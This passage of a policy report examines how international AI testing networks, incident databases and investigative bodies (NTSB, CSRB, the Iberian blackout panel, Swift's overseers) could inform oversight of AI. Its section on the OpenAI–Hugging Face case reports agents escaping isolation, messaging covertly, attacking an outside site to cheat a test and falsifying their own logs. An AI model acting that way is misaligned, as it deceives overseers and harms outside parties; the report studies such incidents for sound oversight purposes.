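The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's role grew, but only on the design side. In the second exercise it marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. The published reports do not record Kenya running a model in either exercise.

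Money doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialise in languages, but Adan and colleagues worked only from published documents, which can't show whether an institute chose its role. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than other institutes' work. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, which leaves seven of the 29 records blank.

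Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. But the dependence is also a practical problem. Nothing in the reports suggests that Kenya's institute could check a new model for the same kinds of fraud next year without asking Singapore.

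The division of work may also affect accuracy. Kiswahili was one of the languages in which the AI markers were least reliable, and the Kenyans who could best spot their mistakes did not control the marking system. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the arrangement caused the errors. The markers were also unreliable in Telugu and Hindi, and no Indian institute belongs to the network.

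Their remedy is to have each member lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it, and to give each member direct access to the models and computing power. Members could also keep the data and tools they helped to build, and publish separately. This would cost more than running everything in Singapore, and results from ten scoring systems would be harder to compare than results from one. The single ethics board suggests a cheaper compromise. Members would supply local context, such as Canadian copyright law, which the coordinator would have to take into account while keeping charge of the overall method. This would improve the test but would not make the members more independent.

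### A database that few others joined

A coordinator can also offer a common system that hardly anyone uses. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, inspired by aviation accident records. He expected companies and governments to collect incidents too and share them in a federation. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, reports that the federation has not formed as he hoped.

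A lack of common standards doesn't seem to be the main reason. The database contributed to a reporting framework at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which led to work on international standards. McGregor blames legal risk instead. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were pending the outcome. Companies do collect some of the same information in complaints and bug reports, without calling it harm.

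Governments already share information about security flaws in software, and most people regard this sharing as useful to everyone. Records of harm from AI are more politically contentious because they could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and broaden the collection later. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This could make each company's products safer, but it would not tell other companies what had gone wrong.

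McGregor founded the database, so this is an insider's explanation, and he doesn't test it against other explanations. It does fit the contrast with medical research, where NIH could make hospitals use one board because it paid for their studies. The database had nothing comparable to offer or withhold. In Provan and Kenis's terms, the contributors did not agree enough on goals, and better administration could not make up for that disagreement.

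### When everyone should use the same test

A coordinator might standardise both the scoring of answers and the prompts and settings that produce them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the NAAIMES network's first guidance on good practice, advises evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria. How far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A test of how much a model can do reveals little if the prompt suits the model badly.

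Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a hacking test, and that the choice of prompt affected this test as much as it affected reading comprehension in 2024. The model would score 73.3% with the British prompt and 82.7% with the American one, so it would need the safeguards only if tested with the American prompt. The higher score is the relevant one because the law is meant to address what a determined criminal could achieve. If a coordinator made everyone use the simpler British prompt, the results would be consistent, but the model would not get the extra safeguards.

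A uniform method is better for measuring change. If testers want to know whether this year's model is more likely than last year's to help with fraud, using new prompts could make the models seem to differ when they don't. The same applies when a buyer compares two models for a particular use, such as answering customers' questions.

Common scoring needs exceptions too. An AI marker that is right less often in Telugu than in English applies a different standard in each language, even though the marker is the same. The guidance recommends checking automated marks against human judgement on a representative sample, and a multilingual exercise would need such a sample for each language.

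The network published this guidance in July 2026, about 20 months after its founding, and left tests of agents largely to other documents. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A February post from the AI Security Institute reported that members could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. Having a coordinator has not made agreement quick, because Britain guides the network's work but still has to persuade the members. A coordinator with the power to decide would be faster, but it could also make a poor method standard before anyone had tried the alternatives.

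The cybersecurity tests of 2025 suggest a way to limit this risk. Every institute that runs models would complete a small common set of tests, then use some of its time for its own variations. The coordinator would score all the results the same way and publish them together, including those that contradict the common test. However, variations take a lot of time. In 2025 the models took so long to finish the puzzles that the institutes had time for only two changes to the prompts and two to the tools. Running fewer repeat attempts could free time for more variations, since going from five attempts to ten had barely reduced the uncertainty.

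Members also need to be able to start a test without the whole group's consent, or the common method could become another joint-decision trap. Singapore and South Korea did this after the third exercise showed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the two institutes tested for this problem on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. They compared results across two implementations of the test, so each could check the other without waiting for the remaining eight members.

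## Who should investigate a serious AI incident

Investigators can't rerun a serious incident the way testers can rerun a test, so they have to rely on the evidence it left. Most of that evidence is usually on the computers of the company whose model caused the incident. Investigators therefore need a way to get it and the freedom to publish what it shows.

Investigations of serious AI incidents could follow four existing kinds of inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a permanent US agency that investigates air accidents and other transport disasters. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) brought together American officials and company experts to study major hacks. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, European grid operators and regulators formed an expert panel. AI companies have so far relied on inviting outsiders, as when OpenAI let three researchers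 study its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| | NTSB | CSRB | Iberian blackout panel | Researchers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | The NTSB, under its legal mandate | The homeland security secretary | EU rules, for any blackout of the highest severity | OpenAI |
| Who carries it out | Full-time staff, with experts from companies | Officials and private experts, part-time | 49 people from operators and regulators | Three researchers |
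| Power to compel evidence | Subpoenas | None | None of its own | None |
| Who controls publication | The NTSB | The board | The panel | The researchers, but OpenAI can redact |
| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks its recommendations | Recommendations only | Recommendations; authorities handle enforcement | Outside the agreed scope |
| Who can end it | Congress; the president can remove members | The administration | The EU, by changing its rules | OpenAI |

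### An investigator that companies help but don't control

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in the mid-1970s. The department regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so it may share the blame for a crash. The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. The board can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

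If an engine breaks apart in flight, the NTSB appoints an investigator in charge, who sets up groups to study the engine, flight recorders, maintenance records and so on. The aviation regulator joins by right, and the NTSB can invite the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union as **parties**. Parties send technical experts, but not lawyers or insurers. The engine maker's expert can help examine a broken blade and explain how it should have behaved. The NTSB's own staff then analyse the evidence. Parties may propose findings, but only the board members vote on the probable cause.

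No agency could employ a specialist in every engine, and an AI investigator would have the same difficulty with every company's training methods. The party system gives investigators that knowledge, and companies get early news of faults they need to fix. The NTSB can withdraw this benefit, as it did in 2018 when it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California for publishing information about the crash too soon. The NTSB finished the inquiry without Tesla, which an investigator who needed Tesla's permission might not have been able to do. In 2020 it found that Tesla's driver-assistance system had steered the car towards a barrier while the driver was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and that Tesla did too little to check that drivers were paying attention.

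The system still has a built-in conflict of interest. Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND warned in 1999 that the parties are often the companies that victims' families will sue, so they have a strong reason to steer the inquiry away from their own mistakes.

The NTSB relies mostly on persuasion to get its recommendations adopted. The transport department must reply to them within 90 days but can reject them, and companies can ignore them. When the NTSB finished its report on the California crash, Tesla had still not formally answered recommendations from 2017. After a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the NTSB took a year to issue its recommendations. The Independent's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (2026) reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly criticised a House bill presented as implementing them.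 A permanent body can at least keep up this pressure after news coverage fades.

A statute does not keep politics out either. In May 2025, the Trump administration removed the NTSB's vice chair while the collision inquiry was still open (Local 10, *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair*, 2025). But the remaining members and staff finished the inquiry.

### How a board without subpoenas examined Microsoft

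President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, loosely modelling it on the National Transportation Safety Board. The order directed the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered US government networks. The board instead studied a flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software. CyberScoop reported that the board's chair, Robert Silvers, when asked about a SolarWinds review, said the board and the White House had together judged Log4j the best use of the board's time at its launch. A board that depends on an administration for its assignments can therefore pass over an incident.

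The US Cyber Safety Review Board's best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, using a secret Microsoft key they had obtained to forge proof of identity. The homeland security secretary gave the case to the board in August. Eight officials and four people from outside government took part and interviewed 20 organisations.

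The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The State Department noticed the hackers before Microsoft did, and only because it paid extra for detailed logs.

The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation for the theft of the key. In September 2023 the company had published what it thought was the likely explanation. It admitted to the board in November that this was inaccurate, but corrected the public statement only on 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Until then, customers could reasonably think that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it, when it had drawn up 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the hackers had got the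 key.

The board did all this without any power to compel evidence, because Microsoft cooperated fully. Microsoft sells a great deal to the US government, so it had good reason to help. Greene (2025), in *What’s Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, expects other companies to be less helpful and wants the board to have a limited subpoena power that officials outside it would have to approve. He also credits the board's report with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell all staff to put security first. Greene led the drafting of the executive order and later joined the board, so he has an interest in its success.

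### Disputes over conflicts, and a sudden end

Some companies feared that the board's private members would learn their rivals' secrets. The Washington Times (2024) reported that John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objected even to a version in which those members had no say over subpoenas. The Microsoft inquiry could raise the same concern because its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft and was one of the 20 organisations interviewed. He had left CrowdStrike several years earlier, and nothing in the report suggests that he favoured it.

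Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a board without any potential conflicts of interest would be too "disconnected from these systems" to do meaningful work (Federal News Network). He proposed a core of full-time members. Wheeler (2024), who has worked in both aviation and cybersecurity, told senators that the board should be full-time and independent, with more than five staff and a formal but limited role for industry. Greene would also let the board add temporary voting members, since conflicts often forced its regular members to step aside. All three proposals would move the CSRB towards the NTSB's design, in which companies supply knowledge but don't vote.

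The board's position inside government caused more trouble in late 2024, when the board was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. It reported through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which was also helping the victims. GovExec's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports Alperovitch's account that some victims told CISA they would not share details because they expected the board to get them. Greene, then at CISA, spent weeks assuring companies that CISA would not pass on what they told it. He now says the board's link to CISA was perhaps its designers' biggest mistake. Developers could react the same way to an AI inquiry based in a government testing centre, because those who lend the centre their models might worry that its staff would later use what they had learned against them.

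The timing was also awkward, since the hackers were still active. CyberScoop quoted JD Work, a National Defense University professor, who thought the board had undercut itself by examining a live incident. Greene agrees that a review should wait until the victims have contained the damage.

The CSRB never finished the review. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory boards, including the CSRB and a board on AI safety, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, said in February that the CSRB had been going in the wrong direction and would return "at the right time". In May, four Democratic senators asked for it back. By September 2025, according to Greene, the administration had kept the executive order without naming any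 new members, so the board still existed but could not investigate anything.

DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) pointed out a year before the dismissals that the board existed only by executive order. The Department of Homeland Security had itself proposed putting the board into law. A law would have made it harder to leave all the seats empty and drop an inquiry halfway through, though the president could still have replaced members.

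### When grid operators investigate one another

European rules automatically triggered an inquiry into the Iberian blackout. The rules grade grid incidents by severity, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that any blackout rated at the top level, scale 3, goes to an expert panel. ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators. The panel included operators from affected and unaffected countries, national regulators, the EU's energy regulator and the centres that coordinate regional grids. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel.

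Neutral leaders mattered because the Spanish organisations were blaming one another, and the Austrian and Hungarian leaders had no money at stake in the dispute. In June 2025 the Spanish government published its own report, with companies' names removed, in which it faulted both the grid operator Red Eléctrica and several power plants. Red Eléctrica mainly blamed the plants, while the power companies blamed Red Eléctrica.

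The panel first collected data and reconstructed the events of the day, then turned to causes and recommendations, according to WattClarity's *ENTSO-E is also investigating the 28 April 2025 blackout*. The factual report appeared in October 2025 and the final one on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout. Separating the two stages gave the public a reliable timeline after about five months and let the parties argue about causes from the same facts. AI investigators could copy this, although five months is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

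ENTSO-E's final report (2026) lists many interacting causes, including swings in the grid's power flows, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. Voltage rose too high and plants switched off to protect themselves, which pushed it up further. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reported that this was the first European blackout caused by excess voltage.

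The ENTSO-E panel that investigated the blackout in Spain and Portugal named no culprit. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2025) quotes the factual report's statement that it does not allocate liability and leaves enforcement to the authorities. Not assigning liability makes it easier for operators to share information that could embarrass them. It also suits them, because ENTSO-E's members are grid operators and an explanation with many causes spreads the responsibility widely. Such an explanation may well be correct, since large blackouts usually have several causes, but having regulators on the panel is important for making it believable.

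The panel also had little power to obtain evidence. Much of the data on a blackout belongs to power plants and local networks, which are not members of ENTSO-E. National regulators can demand records under their own laws, but the panel itself could not issue subpoenas.

AI companies could not copy the membership directly. Austria's grid operator doesn't compete with Spain's, but Google would gain from a harsh report on OpenAI and would learn its secrets while investigating. An AI panel would need leaders from outside the industry, perhaps from government institutes in countries the incident had not affected. The automatic trigger would be easier to adopt. It protects victims when the government or the company would prefer to forget the incident, as long as someone other than the company rates its severity.

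### Three researchers at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks when the models escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to examine what the models had done. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August.

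METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning suggested that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim. Some agents had also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and the researchers found small, obvious falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts.

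The investigators checked whether the evidence OpenAI gave them was complete. On the first visit, planned as the only one, they worked from a selected set of about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them overlapping, chosen by a simple search. They then took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any outside investigator could use this kind of check, with or without legal powers.

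METR took no payment, in line with its policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted.

### What OpenAI kept out of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence came from the last week. The company had said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but the researchers could not examine either activity.

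The two sides had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists topics these questions left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies. How training had produced the behaviour was also out of scope. The omitted topics matter most for preventing a repeat. An air accident inquiry would likewise be of limited use if it described the last week of flights but could not examine the airline's maintenance.

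The researchers also couldn't run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The AI agents that read most of the records for them ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case an AI assistant summarised a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive.

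OpenAI let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. More worryingly, the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a tough report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who has to consider future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

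Readers argued about this on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One commenter wrote that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI controlled access and content. Another thought the team was far too small and its scope too narrow. Others replied that OpenAI had let the researchers return for more data, and that the result was much better than a company report alone.

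The criticism of the terms is fair, but it doesn't undermine the main findings. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it doesn't cover whether OpenAI had been careless. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this much detail. Voluntary disclosure has limits, though, and Representative Greg Casar soon complained that OpenAI had answered his questions without releasing the logs he had asked for. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and had sent OpenAI 16 questions, due on 1 October. A Senate subcommittee can obtain subpoenas, but it has few people who could interpret a thousand transcripts.

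### A review led from the prime minister's department

After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the Australian government investigated the incident itself. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a Rapid Review across several agencies. According to Piper Alderman's summary, the review's 18 recommendations include considering a duty to report misaligned behaviour and hacking by AI agents within a set time, exploring legal protection for people who report incidents and near misses, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

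The government accepted the recommendations and said it had started to implement them, alongside its plan for a new regulator. None of the other inquiries moved from findings to action as directly. But the government was also the victim, since it owned the website. It had reason to dwell on OpenAI's conduct, which it called unacceptable, and less reason to ask whether its own defences had been good enough.

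Australia could instead have used the Cyber Incident Review Board provided for in its Cyber Security Act 2024. The board conducts no-fault reviews and can require companies to hand over documents if they refuse a voluntary request. Both features address complaints about the American CSRB. A minister appoints the board, so it isn't fully separate from government, but it would have been more independent of the agencies whose website had failed.

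### What reformers want, and who could do it

The think tank GovAI took the Hugging Face attack as a test of existing law. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely. Kara made seven recommendations:

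- make developers report near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something
- specify which data developers must keep
- try out legal protection for early and candid reports
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

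An investigator would depend on these changes but couldn't make most of them alone, because they need a law or a regulator. At OpenAI, for example, the copy of the agents' messages dated from 20 July, and by then the agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered them but couldn't rule it out. A rule on preserving data would have required copies that agents could not reach, much as aircraft carry flight recorders built to survive a crash.

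An agency like the NTSB is best suited to compulsory investigations and to checking whether companies have fixed the problems. It can demand evidence, and its staff will still be there a year later to ask what the company has done. A regulator would still have to punish a company that did nothing. A board like the CSRB could investigate if a law gave it subpoena power and protected it from being dissolved, but its part-time members would find it harder to follow up. A panel like the Iberian one could produce good technical lessons and spread them through the industry. An investigator that needs the company's invitation can't meet a requirement to investigate, because the company can refuse.

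METR asked for more than Kara did in the search for root causes. It published its call shortly before going to OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

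In visits totalling six days at OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and the interviews but not the main model or the training data. So even a fairly cooperative company did not meet METR's own standard. An agency with legal powers could demand the rest and hire METR or similar groups for the technical work, so it would not have to employ every specialist itself. The developer's engineers would take part as the engine maker's engineers do, explaining their systems without choosing the questions or the dates.

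Such an agency would need a high threshold for opening an investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents across the major developers, and analysing one incident for six days used $400,000 of computing. Retraining models would cost far more. The agency could investigate only the few most serious cases, and its staff could study near-miss reports the rest of the time. Greene suggests something similar for the CSRB, whose support staff would otherwise have little to do between reviews. According to Common Dreams, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called in September 2026 for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, but Congress has not created one.

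Companies could improve on the OpenAI terms in the meantime. They could agree before any incident that investigators will set the dates and questions, that the company will preserve the models and logs, and that a neutral person will settle disputes over redactions. A company negotiating during a crisis is unlikely to offer as much.

### Candour and blame

Investigators can only learn from events that somebody reports. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

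The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents get no protection. The scheme now receives more than 100,000 reports in a typical year.

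Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment, except for gross negligence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, wrote that it received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law had made it safe for controllers to report mistakes they were already making. It also made it an offence not to report, so a country can combine protection with a duty to report. More reports don't prove that flying became safer, but they gave Naviair far more chances to find problems.

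AI companies have similar fears about lawyers, and McGregor blames these fears for companies not sharing incidents. Australia already limits how the government may use some information that companies volunteer after a cyberattack. A parliamentary committee wanted to expand these "limited use" protections for frontier AI companies, and the Rapid Review recommended exploring similar ones. Piper Alderman noted that the government's announcement of its planned law didn't mention them.

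Protecting incident reports would go too far if it let a company keep its most damaging records out of court simply by reporting them first. The industry would learn from the incident, but victims would lose evidence they need to win damages. Under American aviation law, nobody may use the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but victims' families can still sue, and investigators' factual findings are generally available to their lawyers. An AI law could likewise protect the report a company files while leaving its original logs open to the courts. The protection should also lapse if the company hid the incident or left out something important.

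Naming companies publicly has benefits too. The CSRB named Microsoft, set out the company's mistakes and got a visible response from its chief executive. The Iberian panel blamed nobody, which may have helped it to gather evidence, but customers deciding whether to trust a particular power company learned little from it. It would be reasonable to keep near-miss reports confidential and to name the company after any incident that harmed outsiders. Confidentiality will be harder to keep in AI than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a detailed report may reveal which developer wrote it.

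Employees need protection as well as companies. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report AI incidents. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that it contains no protection for whistleblowers. A company could dismiss an engineer for telling the government about a near miss that the company had decided not to report.

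## Whether many overseers can work under one lead: payment networks and cloud services

A frontier model goes on sale in dozens of countries at about the same time, so several governments may want to test it or investigate the same incident. If each works alone, the developer has to answer the same questions many times, and a small country may get no answer. Financial authorities have handled a similar problem by choosing a lead overseer, which oversees a piece of infrastructure on behalf of all the authorities with an interest in it. The others advise the lead and see much of its information, but they keep their own legal powers.

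### Who oversees Swift

Swift is a cooperative that carries messages between the banks that own it and thousands of other institutions. When a company in Brazil pays a supplier in Japan, its bank may send the instruction through Swift, though Swift never holds the money. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) counts 11.9 billion messages in 2023, from customers in more than 200 countries. A long breakdown would disrupt payments around the world. But Swift is based in La Hulpe, near Brussels, where most of the countries that depend on it have no legal power.

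The central banks of the G10 (a group of eleven rich countries, despite the name) formally arranged in 1997 to oversee Swift together. The European Central Bank (ECB) also takes part. Belgium's central bank leads because Swift is a Belgian company. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006), the G10 banks concluded that a joint group would best serve their shared interest in financial stability. They work through four groups.

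| Group | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Group | Specialists from the G10 central banks | Examines Swift's operations and cyber security |
| Oversight Group | Senior officials from the same banks | Sets strategy and decides on conclusions and recommendations |
| Executive Group | Senior overseers | Takes those decisions to Swift's board and managers |
| Oversight Forum | The G10 banks and those of other large economies | Discusses conclusions, priorities and selected topics |

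The Executive Group was small at first. The ECB (2005) listed five members: the central banks of Japan, the United States, Britain and Belgium, and the ECB itself.

Suppose Swift's auditors find a weakness in one of its data centres. Swift gives the report to the National Bank of Belgium, whose team monitors the company every day. The team passes it to the other central banks, and the Technical Group questions Swift's engineers. The Oversight Group then decides whether the planned repair is good enough. The Executive Group puts any recommendation to Swift's board, and the Belgian team checks what the company does about it.

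The Belgians chair the meetings and most of the information goes through them, so the other overseers depend on them to pass on what matters. The others can also check for themselves. Swift lists board papers, security audits and incident reports among the overseers' usual sources. When the Oversight Group examined how Swift managed the risks from its own suppliers in 2023, staff from several other central banks joined the Belgians for a week-long review on site.

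### From persuasion to law

For more than 25 years the overseers could not fine Swift or order it to do anything. They relied on moral suasion, central bankers' term for persuasion by an institution that is hard to ignore. It helped that the same central banks supervised many of Swift's owners. The arrangement was based on a memorandum between Swift and the National Bank of Belgium, and on separate memoranda between that bank and each of the other central banks.

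Nikolaï Boeckx, the Belgian bank's head of Swift oversight, wrote in Financial Forum that the overseers wanted a "legal backstop". Their last major review of the arrangement was in 2005, and the rules for banks and payment systems had since become stricter, especially on cyber security. In *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, a bill he introduced with other Belgian members of parliament, Van den Heuvel (2024) argued that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some market infrastructures, such as large payment systems, for which the ECB had made binding rules in 2014.

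The resulting law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a messaging company in Belgium that has averaged at least a billion financial messages a year over three years, once the National Bank has notified the company. Versluys (2025), a risk analyst at the bank, expected the bank to designate Swift during 2026.

The adopted text of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) lets the National Bank demand information, inspect premises and set a deadline for a company to correct a fault. If the company misses the deadline, the bank can charge it up to €50,000 a day, to a maximum of €2.5 million. It can also replace managers, appoint a commissioner who must approve the company's decisions, or suspend the service. A breach of the law can bring a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover. Suspending Swift would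 stop the payments that the overseers want to protect, so suspension is hardly a usable threat and the milder sanctions matter more.

The law gives none of these powers to the other central banks, and their cooperation with the National Bank of Belgium remains non-binding. The National Bank must consult them before it issues general rules or guidance, but the article on cooperation does not require it to consult them before it imposes a fine or issues an order. If the US Federal Reserve wants Swift penalised, it still has to persuade the National Bank.

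### The theft from Bangladesh's central bank

In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent false payment orders through its Swift terminal. They tried to take nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York and got away with $81 million. Swift's central network worked as it should have. The hackers exploited weaknesses in the bank's own equipment, which Swift did not run and Swift's overseers did not examine.

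*Not so SWIFT* (Bergin 2016) reports that more than a dozen current and former Swift directors and senior managers said the organisation had suspected for years that smaller banks used its terminals insecurely, but had not treated this as a priority. Eighteen years of joint oversight had not fixed the problem. The overseers concentrated on Swift and each country's bank supervisor concentrated on its banks, so neither focused on the terminals.

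Fortune's *Banks Need Tighter SWIFT Security, Central Banks Warn* (2016) reported that the Oversight Forum then urged bank regulators to scrutinise their banks' procedures. Swift created a Customer Security Programme, which requires users to apply security controls, report each year on whether they meet them and have someone independent check their reports. The overseers help revise the controls annually.

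Swift told the overseers that, since the start of 2021, no customer had reported a fraudulent message being sent over the network. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from Swift itself and relies on banks to report their own incidents.

Getting national supervisors to use the new information has been harder. Swift offers them the banks' answers, which could help them decide which banks to inspect. But some countries have several supervisors, so it was hard to work out whom to sign up. The National Bank of Belgium also reported that those who had joined used the data less than the overseers had hoped. A lead overseer for an AI model would face the same difficulty with the hospitals, banks and software companies that build on the model.

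### What a lead leaves to the others

The international rules for such arrangements come from a committee of central banks (CPMI) and an organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO). Under Responsibility E of their 2012 principles for financial infrastructure, at least one authority should take responsibility for organising cooperation between authorities. If none volunteers, the infrastructure's home authority is presumed to take the role. Authorities should also give one another advance notice, where practicable, of important rule changes and adverse events.

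Responsibility E also limits the lead's role. CPMI-IOSCO's *Responsibility E* (2019), a collection of authorities' experience, quotes the provision that cooperative arrangements "in no way prejudice the statutory or legal or other powers" of each participant. A central bank that disagrees with the lead can therefore still act at home, for example by limiting how its own banks use the service. It also can't use the lead as an excuse for its own inaction, because its legal duties remain the same.

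In practice, many authorities rely heavily on the lead's judgement. They may have no staff who know the infrastructure. In a large group, the final decision may not reflect their views even when the group works by consensus. CPMI-IOSCO describe arrangements with three to more than 20 authorities. A 2015 assessment found that countries applied Responsibility E very unevenly, partly because many of the arrangements were new.

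Cooperation has worked well in emergencies. The central banks that jointly oversee CLS, a system that settles currency trades, had agreed in advance how to reach one another in a crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, they held several calls a day and brought in another authority that had useful information, without having to negotiate confidentiality terms that weekend.

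Another practice is useful for routine changes. Before one infrastructure asks its main regulator to approve an important change, it sends the plan to all the cooperating authorities, answers their questions and waits until none objects, which typically takes a month. The main regulator still makes the decision, but by then it knows what the others think.

### How the EU examines a cloud company

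The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, creates the role of lead overseer for technology companies that many banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. Three EU agencies share the oversight: one for banking, one for insurance and pensions, and one for securities markets.

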